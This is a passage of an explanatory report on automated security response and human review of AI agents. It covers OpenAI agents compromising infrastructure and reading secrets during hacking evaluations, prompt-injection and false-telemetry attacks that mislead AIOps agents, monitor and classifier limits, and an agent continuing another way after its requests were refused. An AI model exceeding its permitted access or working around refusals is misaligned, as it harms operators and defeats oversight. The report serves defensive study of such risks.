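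A page also doesn't stop a run by itself. The claim holds only if whoever answered the page would have stopped the run, and OpenAI had just restarted the evaluation despite an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI later required staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule makes a pause more likely, but it wasn't in place in July.

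OpenAI also says in its technical report that auto-review, Codex's model-based check on risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested in preliminary experiments. The report doesn't state how many transcripts OpenAI tested or how many harmless actions auto-review flagged. Because the experiments used recorded transcripts, they can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. If a reviewer stops 90% of attempts and 20 agents each try once, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If the agents share a message board, one agent's success can benefit all of them.

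The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they used ChatGPT's harness and instructions. This improvement came from prevention and required no detection. But even if it had reduced the number of attacking agents from 700 to seven, the attack might still have happened, because a single agent found the credentials and the first way in.

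A more convincing test of the monitors would use versions that OpenAI had finalized beforehand, on incidents that it hadn't used to improve them. It would also include many hacking evaluations in which the agents stayed within bounds, to measure how often the monitors would have paged someone about those.

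## How automated response goes wrong

A pause one minute after the alert on 19 July could have spared OpenAI more than five hours of intrusion. But software that acts that quickly can also stop legitimate work on thousands of machines before anybody notices. Some of these failures are accidents, and attackers can cause others deliberately.

### Wrong verdicts that stop legitimate work

On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released a new detection rule for Defender, the security software built into Windows. The rule made Defender flag genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware and, on some machines, remove them (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, so a machine without them may reject legitimate software.

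Microsoft had good reason to hurry, because DigiCert had suffered a security incident and revoked 60 compromised certificates, several of them linked to a malware campaign. Microsoft wrote the Defender rule to protect customers from malicious certificates, but made it too broad. Some organisations then mistook the alerts for active infections and rebuilt whole systems, which did more damage than Defender had.

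Microsoft's corrected update restored the certificates automatically, but only on machines that installed it. Notebookcheck reports that administrators who restrict updates had to check the restoration by hand, and that some users still saw the false alert on a later version.

Defender has made similar mistakes before and since. In November 2025, it flagged harmless activity in two standard Windows programs and may have stopped webcams from working, according to York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025). TechSpot reports that in September 2026 Microsoft resolved another error that had caused Defender to flag Google Search links.

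We can't tell from these incidents how often automated response goes wrong on an average machine, but tests give a rough idea for agents. Zhang and colleagues' tuned auditor flagged 5.9% of safe runs, so a harness that paused every flagged run would interrupt about one legitimate task in 17.

A wrong verdict can take far longer to correct than to reach. Mechdyne, an IT services company, describes how security software quarantined machines because of a file from N-able, a supplier of IT management tools. Mechdyne suspected a false alarm but kept the machines offline until N-able confirmed that nobody had tampered with the file. This was the right decision, since only N-able could be sure, but the machines' users had to wait for its answer.

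The best protection is to choose the narrowest action that stops the harm. Carignan (2026), an executive at Darktrace, which sells autonomous response, concedes in *When Guardrails Break* that a badly chosen response can do more damage than the original incident. Carignan recommends interrupting only the risky behaviour, such as one unusual connection, while the agent's other work continues. Someone still has to investigate after a narrow block in case the attack is real.

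### Attackers who provoke the response

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stopped almost all the password guesses in the ConnectWise campaign. But lockouts also let a stranger shut out a real user by repeatedly entering wrong passwords under that user's name.

Agents give attackers new ways to trigger a harmful automated response. Suppose a company pauses every agent that reads a prompt injection, and 200 of its agents read the same mailbox. One email with a clumsy injection would pause all 200, even if none of them would have obeyed it. A better policy would withhold the email and pause only the agents that began to follow the instruction.

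Automatic blocking of network addresses has a similar weakness, because some protocols let a sender forge a message's source address. An attacker could forge the address of the company's own name server, and a firewall that blocked that address would cut off a service that almost every program needs. A list of addresses that software may never block prevents this mistake. But the attacker can instead forge a customer's address that isn't on the list, and the list also protects an intruder who really does control the name server.

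*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) described a slower version of this attack before language models became common in security. The paper considers defensive software that uses reinforcement learning to learn how to respond to events on a network. An intruder who controls a few machines can use them to generate misleading activity, so that the software learns responses that suit the intruder. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker could edit the software's observations directly. In this attack, the software accurately observes events that the intruder has staged.

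*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies small distortions in telemetry that make normal activity look like data theft, so that a defence responds to a theft that isn't happening. The proposed system filters observations through a model of cause and effect, has two opposing decision-makers check each response, and restricts the order in which actions can be taken. This reduces unnecessary responses, but the guarantees assume that the distortion stays below a fixed size and that the attacker leaves at least one source of telemetry trustworthy.

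### False telemetry that misleads a model

Some companies use agents to diagnose and repair faults in their computer systems, a practice called AIOps. An alarm starts the agent, which reads logs and measurements, decides what went wrong, and recommends or carries out a repair. But the logs contain text from outsiders. If a website records failed logins, for example, its log includes whatever each visitor typed as a username.

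In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use this text to mislead an agent. Their attacker used only the public side of an application, without privileged access. The planted text gave a plausible but false explanation for a fault and suggested a harmful repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that has a known security flaw. The attacker could usually also set off the alarm, and so choose when the agent would read the text.

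The researchers ran five trials of every combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Another model judged whether the proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

In the same setting, the researchers tried ten standard prompt injections on the agent that had been easiest to mislead. It never proposed the harmful repair, and more than half the time it recognised the telemetry as malicious. A false diagnosis works better because the agent can accept it without abandoning its task. Three detectors designed to catch prompt injections also consistently missed the false diagnoses.

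A person checking the agents' work might not have noticed either, because the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details, such as the exact version of the server software. Current models would probably reject more of the planted text than these two older models did, but cover stories still led Gemini 4 to close some real alerts in Canale's study.

Pasquini and colleagues then built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. During setup, the software sends a unique marker through every public entry point it can find and searches the telemetry for it. It creates a template for each kind of record that identifies the fields outsiders can fill. When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same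 label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one visitor caused 50 errors. People can still read the original records.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents remained about as good at diagnosing faults. The defence needed 12 to 132 templates per application. It can still miss a field that was not found during setup, or text without a regular structure. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who has tampered with the agent's tools.

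Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI systems in security operations centres (SOCs) too, but their defence, AIOpsShield, may work less well there. It depends on outsiders' text being of little use in repairing a fault, whereas in a security investigation that text is often the main evidence. If AIOpsShield replaced the hidden sentence in the supplier's proposal with a label, an analyst's agent could no longer tell why the customer list had left the company. A SOC might let one model that can't take any actions read the original text and report only fixed categories to the rest of the system, though an attacker could still try to influence which categories it reports.

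Decoys make the problem worse, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026). Anyone who stores a file in the cloud chooses its name, and the provider records that name exactly. If a decoy accepts new files, an intruder can write text in the file names, knowing that a defender will read it. A fake credential gives intruders less room to write because they can only try to use it.

Checking several sources against one another also helps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests extracting comparable features from metrics, traces and logs, and treating them as consistent only if

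d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ

Here d measures how much the sources disagree, and δ is a limit set using telemetry known to be clean. If a log records a huge upload but the network counters barely change, d will be large and the software can delay an automatic response. But sources can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they all depend on the same compromised machine.

*HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs attacks from telemetry by comparing several sources. When an attacker added forged network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily total, the system's precision fell by 8.7 percentage points. That loss is modest for a person writing a report, but an automated response might isolate a machine for each false connection.

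Attackers can also forge records gradually. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries based on records of which ones worked. An attacker reports false failures for safe libraries and false successes for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious library. Warning signs include a mismatch between the number of events sent and received, and a single customer accounting for 90% of a tool's reported failures.

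### One mistake on every machine at once

The software failures with the widest effects can happen without an attacker. CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 and OpenAI's outage of December 2024 are relevant here, although neither was an automated reaction to an attack. Automated defences use the same kind of central system, which can change a whole fleet of machines within minutes.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the July update as part of regular operations. The update contained new rules for collecting telemetry about possible attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules had 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules, and those used in testing, accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to look it up. One of the new rules required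 a specific value, so the program tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist. Because the program ran in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole machine.

The CrowdStrike update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, which averages to about 109,000 per minute. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

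TechTarget notes that withdrawing CrowdStrike's July update did not fix machines that had already installed it. Staff had to apply a workaround to each one by hand unless their organisation could automate the job, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release rule updates in stages, starting with a small group and collecting telemetry before moving to a larger one. If the July update had gone to only 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules.

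Releasing a change in stages only helps if each stage lasts long enough for a fault to appear. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces OpenAI's December outage to a new telemetry service. The service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control system, and each request took more resources to process in larger clusters. OpenAI had found no problem on a test cluster, but on the largest clusters the requests overwhelmed the control system, which other services needed to find one another.

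Those services had saved one another's addresses, so they kept working until the saved copies expired, which took about 20 minutes. OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters in 29 minutes, before the full extent of the damage was visible. It would probably have caught the fault if it had waited 30 minutes after changing the first large cluster.

OpenAI's alerts went off three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm. But they had to use the overloaded control system to remove the new service, so full recovery took until 7:38 pm. OpenAI promised to build emergency access to the control system that would work under any load. An automated defence needs similar emergency access, because a faulty response may block the connection that engineers would use to undo it.

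Two outages at Cloudflare, whose services are used by roughly 20% of websites (Krebs on Security, 2025), came closer to a failed response. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the outage on 5 December 2025 began while engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main protective change gradually. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, which took effect across the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before, and it exposed an old bug. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

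The 18 November outage had lasted longer. A database change doubled the size of a data file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection system, and the network failed after the file spread to every machine (Cloudflare, 2025). Neither outage involved an attack. In a later plan, Cloudflare said the main thing the outages had in common was the ability to change settings everywhere within seconds.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its software to keep using the old configuration when it can't read a new one, and to fail open if there is no old one. Failing open keeps websites running, but it also lets bots through. Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of its services for different groups of customers, so that a fault in one copy affects fewer of them.

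Hurried defence may have contributed to another series of outages in November 2026, according to Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos. He thinks organisations are rushing to patch and harden their systems before AI attacks get worse (Alspach, 2026, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages*). The evidence is thin so far. The companies' own explanations, reported in IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, include a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and, at Microsoft, a network change that exposed a defect in an earlier fix.

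During a real attack, staged release leaves most machines without a new rule while the rule goes through its early stages, which might take half an hour. A rule that applies to every agent still needs those stages, even when the threat is urgent, but a block on a single tool call can skip them because it affects only one action.

### Lost evidence and partial removal

A fast response can destroy the records that investigators need. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July 2026, it also erased the message board the agents had been using to cooperate. Organisations that rebuilt systems after Defender's DigiCert alerts may have wiped the files that could have proved the alarm false.

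Rolling back an agent can also erase evidence of an attack, because it shortens the session history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the audit log in a separate store that neither the agent nor a rollback can change. They also point out that removing steps from a prompt doesn't undo a changed file or a message already sent. An agent can resume with a clean history while the attacker's file is still on the disk.

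A complete rollback also has to cover the inference server, which can keep cached computations from a deleted exchange. In tests where it did, rebuilding the cache removed the exchange's effect in every case. Restoring a saved copy of the cache also worked, without clearing everything.

Removing only the visible part of an intrusion can also warn the intruder. In the cloud deletion case, if responders had cancelled the token in use, the intruder would have known to switch to another. It is usually better to isolate the affected machines first, save the evidence, and then revoke every known credential at once.

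Saving evidence takes longer than blocking an action. Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at one gigabyte per second takes just over a minute. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, software can freeze the virtual machine almost at once and then copy its memory, so the intruder's programs can't delete anything during the copying. The copy will still lack records that the attacker suppressed earlier. *HunterAgent* describes an attacker who drops up to half of one source's records of new processes while a second source keeps working. An automatic response should therefore save records from several sources, even when one was enough to trigger it.

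### The response system as a target

An attacker who stole the login to software that can isolate any machine and revoke any credential could shut down a company without writing any malware. Such a theft is plausible, because the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a consultancy, warns that intruders often disable or weaken endpoint software before they launch ransomware, and recommends raising an alert whenever the state of the Defender service changes. Disabled software may be unable to send that alert, so a separate system should check for a regular signal from each sensor and treat a missing signal as a possible attack, though a closed laptop will also stop sending signals.

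An attacker could also change the policy, which is less noticeable. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends auditing changes to the rules that define success and failure, since an attacker could redefine an error as a success. Similarly, if an attacker raised the confidence threshold for automated response from 80% to 100%, the software would almost never act, even though the sensors would keep working and analysts would still see alerts.

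Separating a model's judgement from enforcement doesn't stop attackers from tampering with the enforcement. PocketAgents separates the two, but Barbieri and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter its manifests, which limit what each agent may request, or the software that checks them. They list signed agent packages among their next priorities, so that the software could reject altered manifests.

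The response system should also have no more power than each action requires. The account that isolates laptops doesn't need to access servers, delete backups or edit logs. The linked records that Shah and Kathrotia propose would reveal tampering with the logs. But they acknowledge that an attacker can still flood a harness with events or steer an agent towards an unlogged channel, and they offer no solution to either problem.

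### Limits on what one decision can do

Companies can't prevent every wrong verdict, so they also need to limit the damage that one can do. The settings below are illustrative, for a company with 10,000 laptops:

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per decision | One verdict may isolate at most 5 laptops | A real attack may involve more |
| Rate limit | At most 20 isolations an hour | An attacker can use up the allowance |
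| Automatic expiry | Isolation ends after an hour unless someone extends it | A patient intruder can wait |
| Rollback | The software saves the old settings before it changes them | Leaked data stays leaked |
| Protected assets | Software never isolates name servers or payment systems | An intruder may hide there |
| Trial operation | The software records its decisions for a month without carrying them out | The company has no automatic protection in the meantime |

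Suppose the software can isolate at most 20 laptops an hour. If a faulty rule matches all 10,000 laptops, the limit keeps most of them connected. But if malware infects 200 laptops in ten minutes, the software isolates only 20 and leaves 180 connected. An attacker could also use up the limit by setting off 20 false alarms before starting the real attack. The software should page someone well before it reaches the limit, and have a separate limit for milder actions, such as blocking one outside address.

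Automatic expiry works best if the timer runs on the isolated machine, which can then reconnect even if the central system has failed, as OpenAI's did. The alert should stay open after the isolation ends, or an intruder could wait for the timer to run out and continue. Expiry suits temporary blocks much better than deletions. It couldn't have helped the Windows machines that crashed in July 2024, because a crashed machine can't run a timer.

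The list of protected assets needs to include items such as root certificates, as well as machines. A rule that forbade Defender from removing widely used root certificates without further checks would have limited the DigiCert incident. But attackers sometimes install malicious root certificates, so Defender must still be able to remove unfamiliar ones.

A company can use trial operation to make its own estimate of how often the software would be wrong. Suppose the software watches all 10,000 laptops for 30 days, or 300,000 laptop-days, and never recommends isolating a healthy one. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true error rate, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of trials, which here is 1 in 100,000 laptop-days. The software could therefore isolate a healthy laptop every ten days on average. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and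 that the rules don't change, and a faulty update breaks both assumptions.

A trial also leaves the enforcement software untested, because no action is carried out during the trial. Cloudflare's kill switch failed in untested code of this kind. After its 2024 outage, OpenAI planned to deliberately release bad changes in tests to check that its systems would detect them and roll them back. A company can test automated response in the same way by isolating a few spare laptops each week and checking that they come back online.

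## What human review adds and what it costs

Besides limiting the damage from a wrong verdict, a company can have a person check the verdict before or after the software acts on it. How much the check helps depends on when the software requests it and how many checks it has already requested that day.

### Four ways to divide the decision

Suppose a detector reports at 2:00 am that a script on an employee's laptop is sending customer records to an unfamiliar address. The proposed response is to isolate the laptop, and the analyst on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the alert. The company could have chosen any of four arrangements:

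| Arrangement | What the software does | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves first | Pages the analyst and waits | Theft continues until 2:15 | The laptop keeps working |
| The software acts and a person can reverse it | Isolates the laptop and pages the analyst | Theft stops at 2:00 | The laptop is offline until 2:15 |
| The software acts unless a person objects in time | Pages the analyst and isolates the laptop at 2:10 if nobody objects | Theft continues until 2:10 | The laptop is offline from 2:10 to 2:15 |
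| People only set the policy and audit the results | Isolates the laptop under a standing rule | Theft stops at 2:00 | The laptop is offline until the isolation expires or the employee complains |

The ten-minute window in the third arrangement gives this analyst no real chance to object. A 20-minute window would give enough time, but a real theft could then run for 20 minutes. If the analyst sleeps through the page, the script runs all night when the software needs approval, whereas software that acts unless the analyst objects isolates the laptop at 2:10.

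Companies can use the same arrangements for an agent's own actions. For example, a coding agent that asks its user before running a command is seeking prior approval. Much of the evidence about how reviewers behave comes from such requests, not from security teams.

### What a reviewer may know

The analyst may know things that aren't in the telemetry. For example, they may know that the company has hired testers to attack its network this week, that the unfamiliar address belongs to a new payroll supplier, or that the laptop's owner has to file the annual accounts by nine, so isolating the laptop would do more harm than usual. The company can give the software some of this information in advance, such as the dates and addresses of planned tests, but it still needs a person for facts that nobody recorded.

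Sometimes the missing fact is what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's tool calls in place of the user. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

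The user could have settled that question in a second, but an analyst in the SOC wouldn't have known what the user meant either. A request for approval is therefore useful only if it goes to the person who has the missing information.

### Why people approve almost everything

In the same account, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

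Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

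The testers refused just six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so human review added almost nothing to the classifier in this setting.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Someone working on a live payment system would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

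Results from real use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This wasn't a randomised comparison, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

If reviewers tire, a system that asks more often can be less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The chance of stopping a dangerous action is

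share of dangerous actions sent to the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer catches

At the testers' rates, a tired reviewer who is asked about every action stops 5% of the dangerous ones. If a more selective system sent only 90% of the dangerous actions to a fresh reviewer who catches 17% of what they see, the reviewer would stop about 15% of all dangerous actions. That is three times as many, but still far too few to rely on.

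People who tire of approval requests may also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for instance by showing only the command that starts a script. Users could judge such a request better if it listed the files the script would delete.

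Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to letting the agent act and stepping in when necessary, which works only for actions they can undo.

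Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit.

People also become more lenient with agents' finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. They approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Comments per review dropped by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely reason, but they did not measure the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The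 Anthropic experiment is therefore stronger evidence of habitual approval.

### Automation bias

Analysts who check a model's verdicts face a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output and discount evidence against it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) of Microsoft measured this bias in 167 professional security analysts. Each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent, and a control group did not. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each set of emails.

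| Agent's verdict | Classified correctly by analysts who saw it | Classified correctly by the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 54% | 83% |
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 46% | 52% |

Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant. In a queue of 19 harmless emails and one attack that the agent had called harmless, an analyst who saw the verdicts would raise about four fewer false alarms but miss roughly one more attack for every three or four queues. The order of the emails may explain part of the difference, because the group with verdicts saw the suspected attacks first and the control group saw all the emails in random order.

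Bono had told the first group that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, which was true of their queue, but almost half of them still missed the planted attack. Warning people about a system's errors is therefore a weak remedy.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts who see its verdict mostly agree with it. That is reasonable for most of the queue. But the control group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had mislabelled, so a company could also have analysts check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the verdict.

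The design of the review screen also affects what analysts approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A screen that lets an analyst approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusing will therefore produce more approvals.

Expertise probably reduces the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. But Bono's participants were also professionals doing familiar work, so expertise doesn't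 eliminate the bias.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Even careful reviewers sometimes can't tell whether an alert is real. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rule for such cases. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

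The rule makes stopping a training run the default when the evidence is unclear. Staff can still stop the run sooner, or clear the alert and let the run continue, but they need evidence to let it continue. This protects against a natural reluctance to interrupt expensive work over what may be a false alarm.

The 30-minute response target starts when the alert is sent. OpenAI said it aimed to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, so a run could continue for an hour without anyone missing a target. Alerts now usually arrive sooner.

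SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI says staff are "expected" to pause. The difference mattered in September, when the training run that reached the internet continued for about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a stronger version that the company is building, in which software would end an evaluation if paged staff don't respond within a short time. This is the third arrangement, where the software acts unless a person objects. It would cover unanswered pages, but the software would also have to enforce the 30-minute limit to cover cases where someone answers and then hesitates.

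Staff also need to know what counts as a false positive. If it means that the reported activity didn't happen, they can rarely clear an accurate alert. If permitted activity also counts, they could still have cleared the June port sweep by treating it as part of a hacking test. The first definition is safer but stops more harmless work. If 20 alerts a week were false and staff could clear 90% of them in time, they would pause two runs a week unnecessarily.

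### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but that duty isn't yet in force in December 2026. An amendment postponed it in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) give the new dates, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The parts most relevant to agents and security are:

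| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in understanding AI | Providers and organisations that use AI | In force since February 2025 |
| Manage systemic risks, including the model's cybersecurity | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | In force since August 2026 |
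| Human oversight, logging and cybersecurity for high-risk uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | Mostly providers, with some duties for users | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mostly providers, with some duties for users | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a human overseer be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Software that acts first and lets a person reverse the action could therefore comply.

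Many automated security tools won't have to meet these requirements even in 2027. Software that protects critical infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but the detector that monitors it for prompt injection probably wouldn't be.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set a clear standard for when a person is aware enough or when oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation using the system decides whether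 an analyst must check 20 alerts a day or 2,000.

### What official guidance recommends

Cybersecurity agencies have moved faster, though their guidance is voluntary. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its allies advised operators of critical infrastructure on using AI in systems that control physical equipment (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). On 1 May 2026, agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published their first joint guidance on agents. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many companies already use them well beyond those limits.

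The joint guidance also calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), a Greek news report. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the guidance's conclusion that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Later advice deals more directly with incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA was urging tighter access controls and advance authorization after intrusions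 in government and critical infrastructure.

Advance authorization presumably means deciding before an incident who or what may act. A company can combine it with the human approval called for in May by having managers approve specific containment steps beforehand, such as isolating one laptop for an hour, and keeping case-by-case approval for actions with wider effects. Requiring someone to approve every step during an incident would slow containment.

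### Who answers for an automatic action

The employee whose laptop goes offline at 2:00 am needs to know why and how to get it back. The record that the software saves with each action explains most of what happened. To let the employee contest the decision, the company also has to keep:

- the evidence the detector had at the time, and the versions of the detector and any model it used
- the confidence threshold, and who approved it and when
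- whom the software notified, what it showed them and how long they had to object
- who reversed or confirmed the action, and why

The evidence matters more than any explanation a language model writes afterwards, because a plausible explanation may not match what produced the verdict. The employee also needs a notice on the locked screen with a case number and a way to reach someone who can restore access. Given Bono's results, that person should look at the evidence before seeing the verdict.

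If people only set policy and audit, nobody reviews most cases, so auditors have to find the mistakes. Suppose they check 200 randomly chosen isolations and find three were wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that a company's leaders should decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, and accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be wrong. The audit of 200 cases couldn't confirm that the software stayed within that limit.

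Slankamenac's proposal also makes clear who is responsible. If leaders accepted a 2% error rate, they answer for the resulting interruptions, and the security team answers for keeping within the limit. A supplier may be liable for a faulty detector, depending on the contract. With prior approval, much of the responsibility for a mistaken approval lies with whoever designed the process, rather than the person who clicked "approve", if that person had already received 50 requests that day.

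According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it before they deploy it. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident also raise the question of who may approve a restart. Organisations should name a person for this too, given how soon OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations after the July compromise of its package server.

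## When a machine should act without waiting

Before a company can hold anyone responsible for an automatic response, somebody has to decide which responses software may carry out alone. The argument for allowing any of them rests on four premises:

1. Some attacks do their harm before a person can decide what to do.
2. Detectors are accurate enough to act on.
3. A wrong response costs less than a late one.
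4. No cheaper measure removes the need for a fast response.

It is fairly easy to show that some attacks are too fast for people to respond to. How accurate a detector needs to be, and how much harm its mistakes can do, depends on the response it triggers. A detector may be accurate enough to pause one session but far too unreliable to shut down a data centre. The most serious disagreement is about prevention, because ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the known attacks.

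### Attacks that finish before anyone decides

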